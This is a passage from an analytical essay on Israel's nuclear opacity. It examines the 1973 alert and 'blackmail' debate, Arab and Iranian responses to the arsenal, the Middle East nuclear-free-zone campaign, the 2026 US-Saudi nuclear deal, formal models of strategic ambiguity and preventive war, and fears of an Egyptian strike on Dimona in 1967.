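Israel released a large collection of documents about the war in May 2023 (Israel Hayom, *Declassified Yom Kippur War archives highlight painful intel lapses*, 2023). The newer evidence about the nuclear question, mostly in the Ynetnews article, counts against Raz, although the article acknowledges his help in finding documents. According to the article, Dayan had ordered preparations before he spoke to Meir on 7 October. On the morning of 9 October, Galili and others learned that Dayan's directives had led to a state of emergency, which the article compares to DEFCON 2, the second-highest American alert level. Meir's office called Freier in again and told him to drop the matter.

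If this is accurate, Dayan was behind some kind of alert that lasted about two days. It could also explain why earlier versions of Azaryahu's story put the meeting on 8 or 9 October, since he may have combined two separate refusals into one. But the article does not describe what anyone physically did to a bomb or a missile, and an American alert level is a poor guide to that.

It also describes a meeting of generals before dawn on 9 October, at which Dayan called for even the "wildest" measures against Damascus. The censor has cut the words that follow. Ynetnews implies that the missing words were about nuclear weapons. They may have been, but at the same meeting Elazar told the air force to bomb Damascus with ordinary bombs. A few hours later, Kissinger told colleagues that Israel had reported doing so, according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973).

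### The blackmail claim and the American airlift

Hersh's claim about blackmail depends on why the United States sent weapons. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) sets out the American record. On the evening of 7 October, Israel's ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, asked Kissinger for missiles, aircraft and ammunition. Kissinger thought he could supply some missiles and bomb racks but was unsure about aircraft while the fighting continued. At 8:20 a.m. on 9 October, Dinitz admitted that Israel had lost more than 400 tanks to Egypt and another 100 to Syria. The two men then spoke without a note-taker. That evening Kissinger told Dinitz that President Nixon had approved nearly everything on Israel's list of consumable supplies. He also promised that "all your aircraft and tank losses will be replaced" (quoted by JTA). American military aircraft began a large airlift only on about 13 October,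 after Washington failed to charter enough civilian planes.

Burr suggested in 2003 that Dinitz may have used "an element of nuclear blackmail" in his private talk with Kissinger on 9 October. Dinitz and Kissinger both denied it. According to the American record, the conversation was instead about Meir's wish to fly secretly to Washington and plead for arms. Colby and colleagues think this proposed visit was the "blackmail" Kissinger mentioned in his memoirs, because it would have put Nixon under great pressure to agree.

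They also argue that the airlift started too late for an alert on 8 or 9 October to have caused it. That argument is weaker than it looks, since Nixon's promise came less than ten hours after the private talk. A better objection is that the promise can be explained without a nuclear alert, because Kissinger had expected a quick Israeli victory and had just learned that Israel had lost 500 tanks.

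Ynetnews puts the decisive moment later. On 12 October Meir's government sent Dinitz an urgent cable for Kissinger, to use only if nothing else worked. Dinitz met Kissinger at 11:20 that night and asked to see him alone. By 1:15 a.m. Kissinger had said by telephone that the obstacles were gone. The cable is missing from Israel's state archives, and no American record of the private talk has been found. In 1979 Allon remembered "a very serious cable" but could not recall its text.

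This timing fits the airlift much better, but several ordinary causes also fit the airlift's timing. Soviet aircraft had been supplying Egypt and Syria since about 10 October, the attempt to charter aircraft was failing, and Kissinger was hearing that Israel was short of ammunition. He had advised Nixon to wait until 11 October before sending tanks, so he may have meant to give way around then anyway.

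The lack of American records does not settle whether there was a nuclear threat. Colby and colleagues found no trace of one in the minutes of American crisis meetings, where they reasonably expected a threat this serious to appear. But Quandt points out that Kissinger often dealt with Meir through her ambassador without leaving any record in American files.

Dinitz may not have needed to threaten anything. In his 1991 review, Quandt wrote that American officials understood that a desperate Israel might turn to its nuclear weapons, and that this gave Israel some power to blackmail them without making a threat. Kissinger knew about the capability. According to FAS's *New FRUS Volume Declassified After Four Year Review*, he told congressional leaders in November 1973 that Israel could make nuclear weapons in "small numbers". William Colby, then director of the CIA, said the question was "in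 the back of our head" but did not influence American judgement. Any unspoken pressure came from Israel having the weapons, and an alert on 8 October would have added little to it.

### Precaution, signal or one minister's order?

American officials who read a report like the one Quandt remembered could have interpreted it in at least four ways, and would have had little means of telling which was right.

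| Interpretation | What would have supported it | What Washington could see in the first days |
|---|---|---|
| A precaution | Similar steps throughout the Israeli forces | Israel was mobilising all its reserves |
| Pressure for American arms | A demand that mentioned the missiles | Urgent requests for arms, with no nuclear demand on record |
| A warning to Egypt, Syria or the Soviet Union | Missiles left in the open | Nothing known until about 17 October |
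| Dayan acting alone | Evidence that Meir had not approved | Nothing. Her refusal stayed secret |

Other nuclear states have this problem in a crisis, but opacity makes it worse. Israel had no published doctrine or alert levels, so outsiders could not tell what was routine. American officials could hardly ask what an alert meant, because the two governments had agreed in 1969 not to discuss the weapons. Quandt had to infer from the missile's poor accuracy that its warhead was nuclear. If Cohen is right that the Jericho was not yet ready for a nuclear role, that sensible guess was wrong.

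Colby and colleagues conclude that a state can ready its nuclear forces without alarming others if the step looks natural in the circumstances. Raz replies that the case cannot support any lesson about alerts if there was no alert. Even if there was one, the only outsiders known to have noticed it were working for Israel's closest ally, which had no reason to fear being the target. If the report about the brigade near Kyiv is true, the Soviet Union, which backed the other side, assumed the worst when it saw the missiles.

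Historians have the same difficulty explaining why the Syrian army stopped its advance on the Golan on 7 October with daylight left. The military historian Martin van Creveld speculated that Israel might have hinted to Damascus at a nuclear response. Colby and colleagues list more ordinary reasons, such as heavy casualties and a fuel shortage. The timing also makes a hint unlikely. Dayan did not raise the idea of a nuclear demonstration with Meir until after 4:20 that afternoon, and she turned it down.

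## How did Arab states and Iran respond to Israel's arsenal?

Israel's enemies have believed since at least the 1970s that it has nuclear weapons, but Egypt and Syria still attacked it in 1973, Iraq in 1991, and Iran several times since 2024. Each limited its attacks, for example by not trying to take certain territory or not using certain weapons. Israel's arsenal may be one reason for that restraint, but each case has a good alternative explanation.

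### What leaders believed

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was worried about Dimona before Israel had a bomb. JTA's *Israel's Capability to Produce Atom Bomb Raised in TV Discussion* describes an American broadcast reporting that he had threatened "preventive war" if he received "concrete information" about an Israeli nuclear capability. Cohen's *Crossing the Threshold* dates a public threat of war to early 1966. President Johnson wanted to calm Nasser by telling him what American visitors had concluded about Dimona. Levi Eshkol preferred to leave Nasser uncertain, and agreed to share the findings only in June 1964, according to Jewish Virtual Library.

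Historians disagree about how much Israel's nuclear programme mattered in 1967. The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017) argues that it was vital to how both sides saw the threat. Elbahtimy's *Missing the mark* (2018) finds that nuclear concerns had only a marginal influence on Egypt's decisions before the war. These findings are partly compatible, since Nasser could have feared an Israeli bomb without going to war over it.

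Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, was inconsistent in public about whether Israel had nuclear weapons. Colby and colleagues write that he acknowledged Israel's weapons before the 1973 war. Terrill (2009), in *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East*, reports that Sadat and other Arab leaders had also claimed that Israel did not yet have nuclear weapons and was hinting that it did to intimidate its neighbours. Terrill thinks such claims may have helped morale, but that no military planner could safely rely on them.

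The best evidence of what an Arab leader believed comes from Iraqi records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. In 1978 Saddam Hussein, already Iraq's most powerful politician, told a group of officers that when Arab armies deployed, "Israel is going to say, 'We will hit you with the Atomic bomb.'" *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) quotes this and similar remarks from 1979. He evidently had no doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons, even though Israel refused to confirm it. No comparable collection of Syrian or Iranian records is public, so judgements about those governments rest mostly on what they said and did openly.

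### Why did Egypt and Syria limit their aims in 1973?

Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the Sinai, while Syria planned to retake the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in 1967, and neither army planned to invade Israel's pre-1967 territory.

Sadat reportedly said in 1977 to the Israeli defence minister, Ezer Weizman, that he had never meant to go deeper into the Sinai in the 1973 war because "he knew what Israel had", apparently meaning its nuclear weapons. The scholar Shlomo Aronson also thinks Arab planners may have feared that a nuclear threat protected Israel's pre-1967 borders. But Sadat's remark comes from Israeli accounts of a conversation four years after the war, and nobody can check it against Egyptian plans because Egypt's security archives are closed.

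Yair Evron, another Israeli scholar, doubts that the bomb entered Sadat's calculations. He relied on Egyptian military documents that Israel captured during the war, and described the aims in them as "limited and primarily political". Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock. By his own account, he had understood from Henry Kissinger that the United States could do little for Egypt while Egypt was the defeated side. Terrill adds that Egypt also had military reasons to limit its aims, because its supply system could not support a long advance and its anti-aircraft missiles protected only the area near the canal. Sadat may also have expected American forces to intervene before Israel was overrun.

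The geography of the Sinai supports Evron's view. The Mitla and Gidi passes are only 30 to 40 kilometres east of the canal, a long way from Israel's pre-1967 border. If Sadat had feared only a nuclear response to an invasion of Israel, he could have planned to take the passes and more of the Sinai beyond them. Instead, his army stopped roughly at the limit of its air defence cover. On 14 October he ordered an attack towards the passes to relieve the pressure on Syria, but it failed with heavy losses of tanks. Egypt had also fired a Kelt cruise missile at Tel Aviv on the first day of the war, though an Israeli fighter shot it down. A government preoccupied with nuclear retaliation would be unlikely to take that risk.

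Syria's decision to fight also counts against the nuclear explanation. To win Syria's support, Egypt showed it a false plan, Granite I, under which the Egyptian army would take the entire Sinai, up to Israel's old border. Hafez al-Assad, the Syrian president, joined the war on that basis and later complained to King Hussein of Jordan that Sadat had "exploited" him. Assad was therefore willing to fight in a larger war than Egypt fought, against a country that probably had nuclear weapons.

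Fear of escalation may have affected Syria more once the war began. Syria was fighting close to Israeli towns and had no weapon that could threaten mass casualties in return. Terrill cites a report that Syria asked Egypt not to bomb Israel inside its 1967 borders. Syria planned to take the Golan Heights within 24 hours and then get the United Nations to call a ceasefire before Israel could mobilise. That plan would also have made sense against an opponent with only conventional weapons, because Syria's 1,400 tanks faced only 177 Israeli ones on the first day and the advantage would not last.

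The Syrian army's halt on 7 October remains unexplained. Its orders forbade it to advance beyond its objectives without permission from the high command, but those objectives included the Jordan River, which it had not reached. The orders can explain why Syria would not have gone on into the Galilee, but not why it stopped on the Golan. A general fear of Israel's nuclear weapons doesn't explain that either, because Assad had decided in advance that the heights were worth the risk. Terrill also describes heavy fighting until 9 October, when Israeli reinforcements and air attacks stopped the Syrian advance. The halt on 7 October therefore looks more like a pause, for an ordinary reason such as casualties or fuel, than a decision to go no further.

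Israel's arsenal did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking territory that Israel had occupied for six years. It may have helped deter them from trying to destroy Israel, but they did not think they could do that anyway.

### Why did Iraq hold back its chemical warheads in 1991?

Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities during the Gulf War, according to *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* reports that Israeli officials later confirmed that none carried a chemical or biological warhead. Iraq had chemical warheads for its missiles, but Saddam chose not to use them.

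In April 1990 Saddam Hussein threatened to "burn half of Israel" with chemical weapons if it attacked Iraq, as The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* recounts. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) describes intelligence reports reaching him from December 1989 that Israel was preparing a surprise attack like its 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor, so the threat was less reckless than it sounded. In July 1990 Yuval Ne'eman, by then Israel's science minister, replied that Israel would retaliate in kind, a warning that fitted Israel's policy of opacity because it did not mention nuclear weapons.

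The Federation of American Scientists attributes Iraq's restraint to the threat of retaliation, and some captured records support that view. A month before invading Kuwait, Saddam told his advisers that the Americans, the British and Israel would all use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard", according to a transcript quoted in Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* (2025). *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on the same archive, finds that Iraqi leaders prepared for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged what would provoke one.

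Golov read the records differently, concluding that American and Israeli deterrence had some effect but was not the main reason for Saddam's restraint. In his view, Saddam planned to use unconventional weapons against Israel under certain conditions, which never arose. Other transcripts suggest what those conditions were. Saddam expected Israel to answer conventional missiles with conventional missiles, and said he would use "the other warheads" only "in return for the warheads they use". Asked about fitting chemical warheads to the Scuds, he said he would do it only in "great necessity".

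Terrill adds that Saddam never felt that necessity partly because he believed his army could fight the American-led coalition to a standstill with conventional weapons and that his government would survive. His army was badly beaten, but his government did survive, because the coalition stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait. His restraint is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done if American tanks had been approaching Baghdad.

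Saddam's aims may also have given him no reason to use chemical weapons. The usual explanation is that he wanted to provoke Israel into retaliating so that Arab states would leave the coalition. Conventional missiles were enough for that. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) records that he denied this motive when the FBI questioned him in 2004, and said he had fired on Israel because he blamed it for the Arabs' problems.

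Golov probably understates the role of deterrence, because Iraq's plan to use chemical weapons only in reply to Israeli ones already took Israel's response into account. But it is hard to say how much of the deterrence came from Israel. The United States had a far larger arsenal and half a million troops in the region, and its secretary of state had warned Iraq's foreign minister directly. The records are also incomplete. Golov notes that Saddam ordered his staff not to document secret projects and set up a committee to erase the documents on Iraq's unconventional weapons.

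### What do Iran's attacks show?

For decades, Iran avoided attacking Israel directly and relied on allies such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. It first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, launching more than 300 drones and missiles after Israel bombed part of the Iranian embassy compound in Damascus. It fired about 180 ballistic missiles that October. In June 2025, after Israel attacked its nuclear sites and military commanders, it fired hundreds more.

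Iran went further in the 2026 war. On 21 March, one of its missiles hit a building in the town of Dimona, a few kilometres from the reactor, and others struck nearby Arad. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Iran called the strikes retaliation for an attack on its enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA found no damage to the nuclear centre and no release of radiation, according to *Strikes Near Israel’s Nuclear Research Center Mark New Phase of War* (2026). Iran fired on Israel again in early June (The Jerusalem Post, *Why Israel had no choice but to respond to Iran’s missile attack*).

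These attacks are strong evidence that Israel's arsenal does not deter conventional missile attacks on its cities, even by a country without nuclear weapons. Iranian state media treat the arsenal as a fact, so doubt about whether it exists cannot explain the attacks. As recently as November, Press TV's *How renewed US-Israeli aggression against Iran could put Israeli nuclear infrastructure* (2026) threatened Israel's "clandestine nuclear infrastructure" with missiles.

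Iran's missile attacks do not show that Israel's deterrent failed at its main purpose. In the 1960s, Israeli defence thinkers listed four situations as possible grounds for using the bomb. The closest to Iran's attacks is devastating air attacks on cities. Iran's missiles killed civilians and wrecked buildings, but they did not threaten Israel's survival. An Iranian planner could reasonably have guessed that Israel would not respond with nuclear weapons, and could have guessed the same if Israel had announced its arsenal. An announced arsenal did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which had openly possessed nuclear weapons for 30 years.

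It is harder to establish whether fear of nuclear weapons kept Iran from doing more. Iran had a limited number of missiles and launchers, and Israel was destroying them. Israeli and American defences intercepted most of what Iran fired. Iran also presented its attacks as replies to particular Israeli ones, so it had political reasons to keep them roughly in proportion. Each of these factors could have limited Iran's attacks even if Israel had no nuclear weapons.

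### Chemical and biological weapons as a counterweight

Arab governments that could not match Israel's bomb tried to balance it with weapons that were easier to make. Egypt was the first to do this openly. In the early 1970s Sadat said that Egypt had "the instruments of biological warfare in the refrigerators" and would use them if Israel used such weapons first. A deputy prime minister repeated the threat in April 1972. Neither said what the weapons were, so Israel, like Egypt, had to guess what its rival had.

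Egypt also needed a way to deliver them. It had only slow Kelt missiles, and Israel shot down about 20 of these over the Sinai in 1973. Sadat pressed the Soviet Union for something better, and the first Scud brigade arrived on 24 August 1973, six weeks before the war. Egypt then had at least 18 Scuds and nine launchers, but the Soviet Union supplied only conventional warheads. Terrill doubts that Egypt's threat was solid enough to be certain of deterring Israel, and thinks Egypt may not have wanted to test it by appearing to threaten Israel's existence.

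Saddam made the most explicit use of the idea. An intelligence report released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1995) notes that he described his missiles and chemical weapons as a balance to the nuclear and chemical weapons he attributed to Israel. But Iraq had built up its chemical arsenal during its war with Iran in the 1980s and had used it mainly against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, so counterbalancing Israel was a later use for weapons he already had.

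Syria acquired Scuds in 1974 and later built a large chemical stockpile. It used chemical weapons on its own population before agreeing in 2013, under threat of American attack, to give up the stockpile. Egypt has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and justifies this by pointing out that Israel has not joined the NPT.

### Egypt's campaign for a nuclear-free zone

Egypt's main response has been diplomatic. In 1974 it joined Iran, then under the shah, in proposing at the United Nations that the Middle East become a zone free of nuclear weapons. President Hosni Mubarak widened the proposal in 1990 to cover chemical and biological weapons. Israel accepts the idea in principle but says its neighbours must first recognise Israel and make peace.

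The NPT gave Egypt a way to press the matter, because the treaty's members review it every five years and usually try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 1995, when the treaty was due to expire unless members extended it, Arab states accepted a permanent extension in return for a resolution calling for a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never met. The 2015 review ended without an agreed document because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan to call the conference without Israel's consent. The United Nations has held regular meetings on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States have stayed away.

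Egypt has kept Israel's arsenal on the international agenda for half a century without getting Israel to sign any agreement about it. Disarmament may not have been Egypt's only aim, since the campaign requires little of Egypt, gives it a leading role in Arab diplomacy, and answers domestic critics of its peace with Israel. The New Arab also reports that Egyptian strategists fear an arms race their country could neither afford nor win, which is a good reason for Egypt to sincerely want the zone.

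### Did Israel's silence prevent an arms race?

Defenders of opacity often argue that it spared Arab governments from having to respond. An announcement or a test would have humiliated them in front of their people and created pressure for an Arab bomb. As long as Israel said nothing, they could treat the arsenal as a rumour. Kissinger had a similar worry in 1969, when he held that public knowledge was almost as dangerous as possession.

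Egypt best supports this argument. NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* cites numerous reports that Egypt asked the Soviet Union, China and India for nuclear weapons or help with making them. In the 1960s it also proposed a joint Arab nuclear programme, which it would host and other Arab states would help fund. Yet it signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981, according to the Stimson Center, although its leaders believed Israel had the bomb. Arab governments have also at times found silence convenient. After Israel bombed a secret Syrian nuclear facility in 2007, the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* wrote of the "synchronized silence of the Arab world".

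Israel's silence about its arsenal may have made it easier for Egypt to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, but it doesn't by itself explain the decision. Israel was just as silent in 1965, when Egypt was looking for a bomb. Egyptians could also hear about Israeli nuclear weapons without an Israeli announcement, because Nasser and Sadat had both spoken about them publicly. And Egypt had other reasons to ratify. It had made peace with Israel two years earlier, was recovering the Sinai, and wanted foreign help to build nuclear power stations.

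Opacity clearly did not stop four other governments from trying:

| Country | What it did | Evidence that Israel was a motive | Other likely motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Sought a bomb from the 1970s until 1991 | Saddam's private remarks of 1978–79 | Iran, and leadership of the Arab world |
| Libya | Secretly bought enrichment equipment, and gave it up in 2003 | Muammar Gaddafi's calls for an Arab bomb | Prestige, and fear of the United States |
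| Syria | Built a suspected reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | Long hostility, but no statement of purpose, since Syria denied that it was a reactor | Weakness in conventional forces |
| Iran | Ran an organised weapons project until 2003, and continued enriching uranium | Public hostility, and complaints about Israel's arsenal | Iraq, and fear of the United States |

Scholars disagree most about Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons for the CIA after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted such weapons mainly because of Iran and secondarily to balance Israel. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki 2011) uses captured Iraqi records to argue that his interest in the bomb was largely offensive and aimed at Israel. In March 1979 he told senior officials that a single nuclear weapon would keep Israel from using its own, so that Arab armies could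 fight a long conventional war and gradually retake "each meter" of the land Israel had captured in 1967.

The difference is partly due to timing. Saddam made these remarks before his 1980–1988 war with Iran, which killed hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the Survey Group was mainly explaining his policy after it. Israel's arsenal thus seems to have been a strong motive for Iraq at first and a weaker one later. Even in 1979, Saddam wanted to cancel out a nuclear threat that he expected Israel to make in a future war. He was not reacting to anything Israel had said, and an official Israeli admission would have changed little in his reasoning.

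Changes in Iran's nuclear programme are easier to connect with Iraq and the United States than with Israel. Iran revived its nuclear work in the 1980s, while Iraq was attacking its troops with chemical weapons. Iran stopped its organised weapons project in 2003, the year the United States overthrew Saddam. Israel's arsenal and its silence about it stayed much the same throughout.

Israel's attacks may now give Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb than Israel's arsenal does. In October 2025, four months after the June war, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that if he could return to his time as defence minister in the 1990s, he would support building a bomb. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* uses his statement to introduce a reassessment of Iranian policy. In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, Ben-Yishai (2026) estimates that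 the fighting has delayed Iran's nuclear programme by three to five years, but Iran still has its enriched uranium.

### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia may be the next country in the region to enrich uranium, this time with American agreement. On 22 July 2026 the US Energy Department announced a 30-year deal on civilian nuclear power. de Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, reports fears that the deal could start an arms race. American companies would build AP1000 power reactors in the kingdom. Enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026).

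Critics object to two omissions in the Saudi deal. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate Republicans, Democrats seek further information on Saudi nuclear deal* explains that the United Arab Emirates promised in its 2009 agreement with Washington not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, but Saudi Arabia has not. The deal also does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It relies instead on a separate safeguards arrangement with the United States, which covers only facilities built under the deal.

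President Donald Trump sent the agreement to Congress in late August. It takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days unless both chambers pass a resolution against it (Lee, Kim and Madhani (2026), in *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress*). House Democrats introduced such a resolution in September (Zengerle (2026), in *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). The resolution had not passed by early December, and AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could still obstruct the agreement.

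Israel's arsenal does not seem to be the main reason Saudi Arabia wants enrichment. Saudi leaders have said for years that they would match an Iranian bomb, but have made no similar threat about Israel's. Trump has even insisted that the deal will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia establishes diplomatic relations with Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. If Saudi Arabia enriches uranium, it will have the hardest part of a latent nuclear capability, and Iran and Israel will both have to judge what that capability is for.

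## Does ambiguity prevent attack or invite it?

Ambiguity can prevent an attack or invite one, depending largely on whether rivals think they still have time to stop the programme. A rival has a reason to leave a state alone if it suspects the state already has a bomb, but a reason to attack now if it thinks the bomb is a year away. The same reactor or enrichment plant can be evidence for either belief.

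### A rival's calculation

Suppose a rival would gain G by attacking an unarmed state, perhaps by taking disputed territory, and would lose L by attacking an armed one. It believes that the state is armed with probability p. Its expected gain from attacking is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The rival's expected gain from attacking is positive only when p is below G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 90, the threshold is 0.1. At p = 0.05 the rival expects to gain 5 and attacks. At p = 0.2 it expects to lose 10 and holds back. A state can therefore deter attack without convincing anyone that it has a bomb, as long as the possible losses are large enough.

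So far the calculation ignores time. Suppose a state that is still unarmed has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a bomb before the rival can attack again, and that the rival would then lose 60 in bargaining power. If the state is unarmed, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 30. If the state is already armed, an attack comes too late to prevent the loss, so the comparison leaves it out.

| Chance that the state is already armed | Expected result of attacking now | Expected result of waiting, with no programme | Expected result of waiting, with a programme under way |
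|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +5 | 0 | −28.5 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 0 | −24 |
| 0.4 | −30 | 0 | −18 |

At p = 0.2 the rival now attacks, because it expects to lose 10 by attacking and 24 by waiting. The threshold below which it attacks has risen from 0.1 to about 0.31. The threshold would be about 0.22 if an attack had only an even chance of stopping the programme.

In this model, a state is safer when its adversaries are unsure whether it has finished a bomb, but in more danger when they are unsure how soon it will finish one. A leak can make them less sure of both, so its effect on the risk of attack is hard to predict.

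### When doubt replaces a weapon

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, also let the weaker state decide whether to arm. In their model, a small power starts unarmed and can pay for a weapons programme that may fail. It faces a big power and does not know how much that power wants war. The big power may be a dove, which gains nothing from attacking an unarmed state, a hawk, which would attack even if it found weapons, or an opportunist, which would attack only if it thought the small power was unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning more likely to, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. Inspections are cheap and always accurate, but the small power can refuse to admit inspectors.

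If inspections always reveal the truth and weapons are cheap enough to be worth seeking openly, the small power always tries to arm, because an opportunist will attack once it learns that there are no weapons. Without inspections, doubt about whether a state is armed gives an unarmed state some protection, so an ordinary leader may not bother to arm.

A hidden weapon helps an ordinary leader in this model only if someone attacks. If a programme costs 6, has a 50 per cent chance of success and would save the small power 40 in a war, it is worth starting only when the chance of attack exceeds 6/(0.5 × 40), or 30 per cent. If arming is expensive enough, ambiguity makes it so much less likely that even opportunists are better off not knowing whether the small power is armed. But the small power will probably arm anyway if doing so is cheap, and some opportunists would then prefer inspections.

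Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to mistakenly attack an armed state that they would have left alone had they known about its weapons. An armed state might still stay silent, since revealing its weapons could make the big power think its leader is dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity may help or hurt the small power overall, depending on how many opportunists it deters and how many attack by mistake.

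Israel and South Africa don't show the main benefit in this model, because both built bombs while keeping quiet about them. Iraq before 2003 is a closer example. It had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons left by the late 1990s, but Saddam Hussein rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded in 2003, in part because it believed he still had such weapons.

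Saddam may have been trying to influence two enemies at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this problem, with one adversary tempted to attack a weak state and another that wants to attack before the state becomes strong. Iran and the United States roughly fit those roles. Saddam hoped that doubt about his military capacity would discourage Iran, but it also made the United States more suspicious.

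### When a programme is still under way

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that can shift the balance of power by investing in its military. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing. If the state can hide its decision, it may try to present the rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it can attack a state that had decided not to arm.

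Debs and Monteiro's result about transparency depends on the rival seeing the decision to build a bomb. Inspectors can count the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but a leader's intention to build a bomb is much harder to observe. A state with open nuclear facilities can therefore still face the danger that Debs and Monteiro associate with hidden investment.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the passage of time. One state works towards a bomb while the other watches its progress imperfectly, and the two bargain over the issues in dispute. If they don't reach a nonproliferation deal, and the watching state would lose enough from the other's bomb to justify a war, it waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks.

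The programme has two stages, and luck determines how long each takes. The watching state only sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. Bas and Coe's online appendix gives a formula for how the state's suspicion changes while it learns nothing. Suppose the programme has a 30 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second. After one year without news, the watching state puts the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 28 per cent. This rises to 47 per cent after two years, 60 after three and 77 after five. Proof that the programme is still in its first stage resets the figure to zero.

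If the second stage is at least as hard as the first, the watching state eventually becomes almost certain that the programme has reached it. If the second stage is easier, the watching state's suspicion levels off, because a programme that had got that far would probably have finished. With a 50 per cent chance of completion each year, suspicion levels off at about 43 per cent, which may never be enough for the watching state to attack.

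A state that blocks all news of its progress can therefore provoke the attack it fears, even if its programme has stalled. Bas and Coe call such a war "mistaken", because the programme was less advanced than the attacker believed. The attacker in Baliga and Sjöström's model makes a different error, hitting a state that is already armed.

The model also assumes that everyone learns at once when the state gets its bomb, after which the two sides bargain and never fight. This assumption fails for an opaque state, which can finish a bomb while its rivals still think they have time to attack.

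### Did Egypt plan to attack Dimona in 1967?

Israel began to fear a raid on Dimona well before the 1967 crisis. According to the Wilson Center, Yitzhak Rabin, then chief of staff, warned in March 1965 that the site lacked international legitimacy. He said that if Egypt bombed it and Israel wanted to go to war in response, Israel might face "an ultimatum from the entire world". That November he ordered military intelligence to build an early-warning system, code-named Senator, to detect Egyptian plans against the site. Israeli intelligence doubted President Nasser's threats of a full preventive war but took the possibility of a limited air raid seriously.

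Some Israelis looked for a way to reduce the danger. Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad, opened a secret channel to Egypt to negotiate the release of imprisoned Israeli spies and tried to turn it into wider diplomacy. Cohen writes that Israel's approaching nuclear capability was one of Amit's concerns, since it might lead to war or bring Egypt under Soviet nuclear protection. Amit was invited to Cairo, but the Israeli government was afraid to let him go.

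In mid-May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai. Reports on 16 May that it had also moved bombers there led Rabin to warn that Dimona might be a target. On 17 May two Egyptian MiG-21 fighters flew over the site, too high for Israeli aircraft to intercept. The flight and Egypt's demand that United Nations troops leave the border convinced Israel's leaders that the crisis was serious.

Four more MiGs entered Israeli airspace on 26 May, and two flew towards Dimona. Rabin told Prime Minister Levi Eshkol about an intercepted message mentioning coordination between fighters and bombers. General Ezer Weizman said that at least 40 aircraft might attack the site, possibly that night. War on the Rocks argues that Weizman used the flight to press for war and that his argument was spurious, because the reactor was deep underground and had strong air defences. He may have exaggerated, but the reactor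 stands above ground under a dome, next to the reprocessing plant, which Israel had put deep underground.

Egypt seems to have planned an air attack on Israel for 27 May. The main targets included Israeli air bases and probably Dimona. According to later Egyptian accounts, Nasser cancelled the attack at the last moment. The United States had warned him that such an attack would be suicidal, and the Soviet ambassador had delivered a similar message during the night.

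That does not mean Egypt went to war over Dimona. Elbahtimy, who relies mostly on Egyptian sources, attributes Egypt's slide into war to miscalculation rather than to a plan to destroy the site. His account and the Israeli one can both be partly right, because an air force opening a war would attack enemy air bases anyway and might also target a nuclear site. Egypt's records are closed, so the memoirs and interviews on both sides are hard to check.

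The Israeli researchers Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez have a more dramatic theory, that Soviet pilots made the flights as part of a Soviet plot against Israel's nuclear programme. Israel's official military histories do not support the claim about the pilots.

Dimona had a clearer influence on Israel. Because Israeli leaders knew what the site was for, they expected Egypt to want to destroy it, and they took the flights as preparation for an attack. The three formal models omit this effect because they allow only the rival to start a preventive war. Israel attacked first on 5 June, though it also had to consider Egypt's troops in the Sinai and its closure of the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping.

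### The plan to explode a device in the Sinai

During the crisis Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices. Munya Mardor, head of the weapons development authority Rafael, wrote in his diary for 28 May that teams were "assembling and testing the weapon system". Cohen finds no sign that senior politicians or commanders ordered the work. The programme's leaders could not imagine doing nothing while the country was in danger.

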